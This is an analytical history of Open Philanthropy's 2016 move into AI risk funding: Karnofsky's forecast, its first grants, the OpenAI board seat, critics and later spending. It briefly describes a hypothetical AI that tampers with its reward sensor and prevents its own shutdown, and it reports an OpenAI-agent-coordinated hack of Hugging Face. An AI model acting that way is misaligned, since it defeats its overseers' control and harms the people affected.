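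Surveys contributed little to this forecast. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence for the project, considered Müller and Bostrom's poll of the most cited AI researchers the best available. The researchers' median estimates were a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2024, and a 50% chance by 2050. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away. In the collected forecasts, the median date seemed to have moved later by about a year every year. He wrote that people knew "very little" about the timing, and his own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. Karnofsky thought the surveyed researchers had mostly answered off the cuff.

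He gave more weight to long discussions with three friends who worked in machine learning, Steinhardt, Amodei and Chris Olah. Open Philanthropy noted that Amodei and Olah were by then at Google Brain. The friends and three other early-career researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not seem especially long. Many of the problems looked as if they might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

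These estimates reflected a disagreement about how AI advances. Progress will take a very large number of specialised insights if every mental skill needs its own algorithm, but a few breakthroughs might be enough if the brain reuses a few general methods. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, but that deep learning had made the second more believable. On a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. He thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might possibly be enough for transformative AI.

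Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had disputed this in a conversation with Karnofsky and Berger two weeks earlier. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he believed that the brain consists of many modules with different structures, so improving any one of them does little for the whole. Economies, ecosystems and large software projects mostly improve through many small changes, and he expected the same of AI. He added that young AI researchers may be inclined to think their problems are nearly solved. This could be a problem for the forecast, which relied on six of them. The project answered that a few insights might allow a system to learn quickly how to improve itself in many areas. The finished system could then be as complicated as Hanson expected without people having to design all its parts.

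Hanson mainly argued against the idea that a single AI might overtake everyone else within days or weeks, and Karnofsky's forecast does not depend on that idea. It does depend on there being a real, though possibly modest, chance that a few insights suffice. Someone who was 75% sure that Hanson was right, and who gave the alternative a 40% chance of happening within 20 years, would still arrive at 10%.

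A more serious weakness is that nobody outside the group could check its work. The list of problems was unpublished, and Karnofsky said he did not expect to convince readers who lacked their own trusted advisers. He also said he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%. He recognised that this alone would be a poor reason to believe in 10%, but replied that the investigation could have lowered his estimate, for instance by finding a longer and more varied list of problems, and had not done so.

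### What could go wrong, and how much a low probability matters

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he was most concerned about misuse and accidents. A government, terrorist group or other power-seeker might misuse AI to gain an enormously powerful technology. Accidents would come from systems that pursue the wrong goal very effectively. He gave the example of a program that learns to play Atari games by maximising a reward, the game score. A far more capable system of the same type, acting in the real world, might maximise its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from switching the system off. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set, but it would not be what they wanted. Testing might never reveal this behaviour, because a less capable system could not carry it out. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a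 catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions, but that the stakes could still make the risk very important.

He argued that these stakes more than made up for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a policy campaign has a 1 in 100 chance of winning a reform worth $200 billion a year, for an expected value of $2 billion a year. Suppose work on AI also has a 1 in 100 chance of making the difference, but only if transformative AI arrives in time, which has a 10% chance of happening. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000, so the stakes must be ten times as large, or $2 trillion a year, to match the campaign. If the chance of arrival were 1%, the stakes would have to be a hundred times as large.

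The harm from a global catastrophe could easily exceed these multiples. But the required stakes also depend on the chance that work on AI makes the difference. If that chance were only 1 in 1,000, they would rise tenfold again. Karnofsky gave figures for when transformative AI might arrive, but none for the chance that it would go badly or that a grant would prevent this. He had earlier objected to arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes, and he answered that objection by saying he could meaningfully distinguish a probability of 10% from one of 5%. That defends the forecast well, but the chance that any one grant averts a disaster is the product of several probabilities and could be far smaller.

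### Neglectedness and tractability

Only a few organisations worked mainly on reducing these risks. Most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Academic researchers had little incentive to take up the subject. Musk's gift had made the project worry about crowding a year earlier, but he was now putting effort and significant funding into OpenAI, a new nonprofit AI laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale, and believed some existing organisations could use substantially more money.

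OpenAI also counts against the claim that AI risk was neglected, since its funders had committed $1 billion and its aims included reducing risks. Karnofsky accepted that well-funded laboratories might pursue every useful line of work and make Open Philanthropy's own efforts unnecessary. He still thought the case for neglect was fairly strong, because there was little dedicated technical work compared with the number of open questions.

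Tractability had long been his biggest doubt. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he had assumed that its methods would differ so much from current ones that early technical work would be irrelevant. The 20-year forecast weakened this objection, since methods have less time to change if the technology comes soon. He had also learned of problems that researchers could start on right away, such as designing systems that do not tamper with their own rewards, or that notice when their surroundings differ from those they were trained in. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on such problems.

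Even if the early work proved useless, he argued, it would bring more technically trained people into the field, and philanthropy is well suited to supporting a field's slow growth. This is plausible, but it makes failure hard to detect, because almost any grant that employs capable people could count as a success. In the April review he also wrote that AI stood out "unusually strongly" on all three tests. A week later, in May, he was less firm, calling its importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability "reasonable", which fits the evidence better.

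### Asking the researchers

Over about two months, the staff approached AI researchers they did not already know well and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the post. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers. Karnofsky reported finding fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of those who had views seemed generally supportive of the project's plans, but most had not spent much time on the subject. The conversations made the staff slightly more positive.

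Two of the 25 or so were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptics declined to talk. If all ten of the missing people had been strong sceptics, the share would have risen from about 8% to about 34%. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the ten may have been busy, but it shows how little we can infer from the sample about the profession as a whole. Researchers may also be polite to a foundation that is about to fund their field. Like the Puerto Rico conference, the conversations mainly suggest that no decisive objection was widely known among the participants.

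### The danger of an echo chamber, and of doing harm

The conversations with outsiders were partly a response to a reservation Karnofsky had listed himself, that close advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing the project's views. He had addressed the general problem in Open Philanthropy's April post, which said that staff should disclose their connections to whoever makes the decision, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without such ties. After that, the post said, the project should still be willing to make a grant supported mainly by its friends, because an idea that is about to become a great success may have few other supporters. But a bad idea may also have few other supporters. For AI, the precautions were also incomplete, because the conversations with outsiders were often short, while the forecast came from months of discussion among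 friends.

Karnofsky also worried that the project could make matters worse. In his view, publicity about the risks had already led to exaggerated media coverage, and more publicity might bring premature regulation. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or counterproductive, because it could slow down useful and mostly harmless systems or drive research underground or abroad. Researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks at all. People the project paid to study misuse would also have a reason to draw attention to it. He proposed staying in close contact with leading researchers, speaking about the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and considering funding for credible analysis of when governments should intervene, even if it concluded they should do nothing for the foreseeable future.

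## What the 2016 plans produced, and how the AI decision has been judged since

In 2016, Open Philanthropy passed every spending target it had set for its specialists. Karnofsky reported in its review of that year, published in March 2017, that the staff had recommended more than five times as much money as in 2015.

| Area | Plan for 2016 | Recommended in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | Increase grantmaking, no figure | Over $100 million (under $20 million in 2015) |
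| Risks from advanced AI | No target | About $11 million |
| Biosecurity | At least $10 million | Just over $21 million |
| Criminal justice reform | At least $10 million | About $20 million |
| Farm animal welfare | At least $10 million | About $15 million |
| Berger's other US policy work | About $10 million (a guess) | About $3–4 million, plus a renewal of unstated size |

The total leaves out $50 million that the staff recommended for GiveWell's top charities. It also counts recommendations rather than payments. Tuna and Karnofsky had approved these grants, but most approvals depended on a signed agreement and final checks, and it often took months to complete and announce a grant.

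The targets were easy to meet. One $16 million grant to the Center for Health Security, a research group, exceeded the biosecurity target by itself. Karnofsky thought the staff could fairly easily have given away more. Only Berger's other policy work fell short, because he spent much of his time supporting Cockburn and Bollard, preparing the separation from GiveWell and helping the science team with malaria.

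AI received at most 11% of the total, or about 7% if the total includes the money for GiveWell's charities. Karnofsky considered AI his largest bet in senior staff time, but it received the least money of the four causes with a full-time specialist.

### The first AI grants

Four grants made up almost all of the $11 million:

- $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.
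- $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a university laboratory.
- About $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead and Dewey had worked.
- $500,000 to MIRI, the organisation Karnofsky had criticised in 2012.

Karnofsky said the AI grants were meant to create more places in universities for technical safety research, and to support existing organisations with grants that could be made right away. The Berkeley and Montreal grants fit the first purpose, and the other two fit the second. He also mentioned MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in his account of grants to the effective altruism movement, although he counted the money under AI. Nearly a quarter of the AI total therefore went to organisations close to the movement that had influenced his views.

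Karnofsky said he could not yet point to any tangible impact from the work on AI or biosecurity. Other causes had produced tangible results. The Alliance for Safety and Justice, which received 54% of its 2016 income from Open Philanthropy, had helped pass a law in Illinois that it expected to reduce the state's prison population by about 3,000. Farm animal welfare groups had won promises from large food companies that, if kept, would take more than 250 million hens a year out of cages. Karnofsky had warned that AI would take much longer. But his main evidence that the year had laid the groundwork he wanted was that the staff felt "much better informed", had made contacts and had developed a process for technical grants.

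### What the AI work cost

In April 2016 Karnofsky predicted "major opportunity costs" from putting senior staff on AI. A year later he wrote in the Coefficient Giving review that this had not required cutting or suspending any other top-priority work. That claim does not cover science, which was no longer a top priority because AI had already helped displace it from the 2016 goals.

The work on science did move slowly. By March 2017 the staff had looked into several areas but had not finished investigating any. They had also reviewed more than 100 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had declined to fund. Karnofsky now hoped to choose focus areas by the end of 2017 or early 2018, and said he would not be surprised to miss that date too. The staff also spent less time than planned on shared methods, such as comparing the good done by different grants.

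The delay had other possible causes besides AI. The three scientific advisers started only in the middle of the year, and separating from GiveWell took more work than expected. Karnofsky did not publish how many hours the senior staff had spent on AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed to the delay.

Karnofsky had hoped to complete the separation by the end of 2016 but now expected to finish it by mid-2017. The staff also had not published a planned summary of what they had learned from the history of philanthropy, and Karnofsky was no longer sure that they would do so in 2017.

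The year also moved Karnofsky back towards grantmaking led by specialists. Berger had been covering immigration, land use and macroeconomic policy alongside his other duties, and had made relatively few grants. Karnofsky put all three areas into "maintenance mode", in which staff would mostly renew existing grants. Yet Berger, a generalist working part-time on land use, seems to have found something worth funding there. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger, now chief executive, counts the movement to build more housing among the organisation's biggest wins and recalls that a few small early grants had made the organisation the movement's largest funder.

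### Holding the total level

Karnofsky decided not to expand grantmaking or program staff much in 2017. He expected to recommend at least $100 million again, including $70–90 million for the four causes with specialists. Before giving much more, he wanted a better way to divide money between people alive today, animals and the prevention of global catastrophes.

He explained the difficulty in EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*. A simple calculation puts all the money into farm animal welfare if a chicken's experience matters 1% as much as a human's, but into helping people if it matters 0.001% as much. The case for preventing extinction depends in a similar way on the number of future people. Since nobody knows these numbers, the staff planned to split the money into several pots, each with its own assumptions, and to compare grants within each pot.

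For its long-term pot, Open Philanthropy wanted a benchmark that could absorb almost unlimited money and that other grants would have to beat. It chose technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic, and roughly guessed that this would cost $245 trillion for each extinction prevented. Divided among 7 billion people, that is $35,000 per life, before counting anyone not yet born. Karnofsky thought this was in roughly the same range as GiveWell's top charities, although in an interview that February, *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he had put GiveWell's estimate at a few thousand dollars per infant death averted. He stressed that the extinction figure was far less rigorous. Even this rough standard for judging AI grants came about two years after he had made AI a major priority. By then Open Philanthropy was looking for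 three more specialists in AI risk.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In the month it published its review of 2016, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, nearly three times its total AI grants for 2016. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed this partnership in reply.

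Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It considered OpenAI and Google's DeepMind the two leading laboratories openly working towards transformative AI, and thought such laboratories would strongly influence whether safety research became a respectable career. It thought OpenAI could matter far more than groups that studied only the risks if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also expected a close relationship to help it respond to unforeseen developments. OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely at its launch, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be safer to keep some breakthroughs secure, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them.

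Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal ties on the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties matter to the argument for the grant because Open Philanthropy said that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind rested largely on its technical advisers' views. Amodei had also helped to shape the 20-year forecast. The staff consulted other laboratories and safety organisations but did not publish what those groups thought of the plan, so readers could see the conflict of interest but were not given an independent assessment.

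### Critics and replies

Ben Hoffman, a blogger and critic of Open Philanthropy, attacked the deal within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). The grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, so he concluded that OpenAI must be getting something else in exchange for the seat, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He argued that future donors would see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and assume that the experts agreed it was safe.

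A commenter writing as Aceso Under Glass replied that OpenAI already had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's approval. Another commenter suggested that $30 million might have been a large share of what OpenAI could spend, because pledges are not cash. Hoffman answered that this would be worse, since the grant would then have substantially enlarged an organisation whose mission, in his view, increased the danger. His argument depends on harm from either the endorsement or OpenAI's growth, and he assumed more about both than he demonstrated.

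In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman also suspected that OpenAI would eventually make it harder for organisations focused on long-run AI safety to raise money. Coefficient Giving's own figures show that funding for the field has since grown enormously. Some of it might have come sooner or gone elsewhere without OpenAI, but there has been no general shortage like the one he feared.

A later online discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, focused on whether the grant had sped up OpenAI. One participant, who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, was sure that OpenAI would have started anyway. This person thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised outside money and created its for-profit company before 2019. Another participant compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million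 and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough.

The more money a laboratory already has, the less another $30 million improves its chance of success. With enough money for 100 draws, it has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the extra $30 million raises this to 73%. With $1 billion, it is almost certain to succeed already, and the extra money changes practically nothing. The grant's effect on the pace of AI therefore depends partly on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could really have used, a question that had also come up under Hoffman's post.

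Karnofsky has continued to defend the grant. In 2018 he said at EA Global that it was among the grants he was excited about. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, he accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable", rejected the claim that the grant had done net harm, and stressed that much of the grant's purpose had been to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

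His comparison with an imaginary rival is reasonable but very hard to check. Open Philanthropy had planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years, which would ask questions that were easier to answer, including whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did in concrete ways. Readers who later searched for a published version of the deeper review could not find one. In the online discussion, the participant who had spoken to Karnofsky said only that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them.

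Some critics object to more than this one grant. In a comment on the podcast page *Bandwidth rules everything around me*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he considered Open Philanthropy's overall effect "net bad", though he was much less confident of this after allowing for the constraints that Good Ventures imposed.

### An early start and slow spending

Open Philanthropy's later leaders mostly think it was right to start early and wrong to expand so slowly. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called both Karnofsky's 2016 forecast and the early investment in the field "very prescient". But he acknowledged that about $50 million for technical AI safety research in 2024 had been too little. The staff had struggled to hire senior people, had been disappointed by the results of earlier technical grants, and had not noticed quickly enough that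 better AI systems were making such research more productive. Berger thought they had probably also been too slow to hire people to work on protecting AI models from theft.

Even a good forecast may not lead to enough action. Karnofsky's 2016 argument depended on the possibility that AI would arrive early, but as this became more likely, Open Philanthropy's hiring and its view of technical research did not keep up.

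Berger's praise deserves some weight because he was not an early enthusiast. In 2014 he ranked AI a tentative third among catastrophic risks, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) also describes him as somewhat sceptical at first. In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. However, he heads the organisation he is judging, which is now raising money from other donors.

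The letter's best example also comes from after 2016. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Its first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger discloses that his wife works there.) This supports Karnofsky's belief that philanthropy could build the field, but it does not show how well the first four large grants worked.

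Spending has since risen quickly. The letter gives $46 million for technical safety in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from around September 2026, gives a broader total that also includes security and building up the field. That total was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, roughly ninety times the AI total for 2016. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

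Other funders have also arrived. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside list, puts Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, probably because it counts a wider set of grants. Its estimates for 2026 are $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, up from $60 million in 2025, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, up from nothing. The lack of private funders that attracted Karnofsky in 2016 is disappearing, although Coefficient Giving still sees more promising projects than people to carry them out.

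### The forecast at its halfway point

In 2016 Karnofsky forecast at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In late 2026, halfway through that period, Coefficient Giving still described transformative AI as in the future, but possibly only a few years away. It pointed to AI agents that write software, the revenue of the leading AI companies and the rapid growth of AI's abilities. It also mentioned a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, that OpenAI's agents had coordinated over several days. Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped to investigate the hack.

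Berger had given a more measurable sign in March. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. That length had grown so fast that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it. He added that financial bubbles also form when people expect a trend to continue because it has continued so far.

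This progress matters more than the ten years that have passed. Someone who in 2016 had spread a 10% chance evenly over the 20 years, and had heard no news since, should by now have lowered it to about 5%. Forecasters have moved the other way. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, reported in 2025 that users of the prediction site Metaculus put the median date for artificial general intelligence at June 2033. Artificial general intelligence is a different event from transformative AI, but the forecast gives it a better than even chance of arriving within Karnofsky's window. They also wrote that some of the organisation's early views, which had once felt radical, now seemed accurate or even conservative.

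The final outcome will still not settle whether 10% was the right number. Someone who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 would have thought it 90% likely not to arrive by then. If it does arrive, that will be consistent with "at least 10%", but also with any higher probability.

The outcome can still provide evidence for one forecast over another. Suppose a sceptic had said 1% where Karnofsky said 10%. If transformative AI arrives within the forecast period, that result is ten times as likely on Karnofsky's figure as on the sceptic's. If it does not, the result is only 1.1 times as likely on the sceptic's figure (99% against 90%), which is very weak evidence. But arrival would also favour someone who had said 50% over Karnofsky, by five to one. To test whether a forecaster's 10% estimates are well calibrated, we would need to collect many of them and see whether about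 one in ten came true.

Karnofsky had also expected a thorough investigation to support his figure. Later research can test that expectation more directly than the outcome can. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he cited several such studies, including *Biological Anchors*, which compares the computation AI systems use with that of the human brain. He said he thought something hugely transformative was more likely than not this century. These studies use methods that the 2016 discussions lacked, but they also draw on ten years of progress since then, so they cannot show exactly what a perfect investigation would have found in 2016.

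Even a very accurate forecast of when AI will arrive would not show that the grants were good. The OpenAI grant is the clearest example. If transformative AI comes soon, Karnofsky's early influence on the board could prove extremely valuable, but any preparation time lost because of the grant would also matter more.
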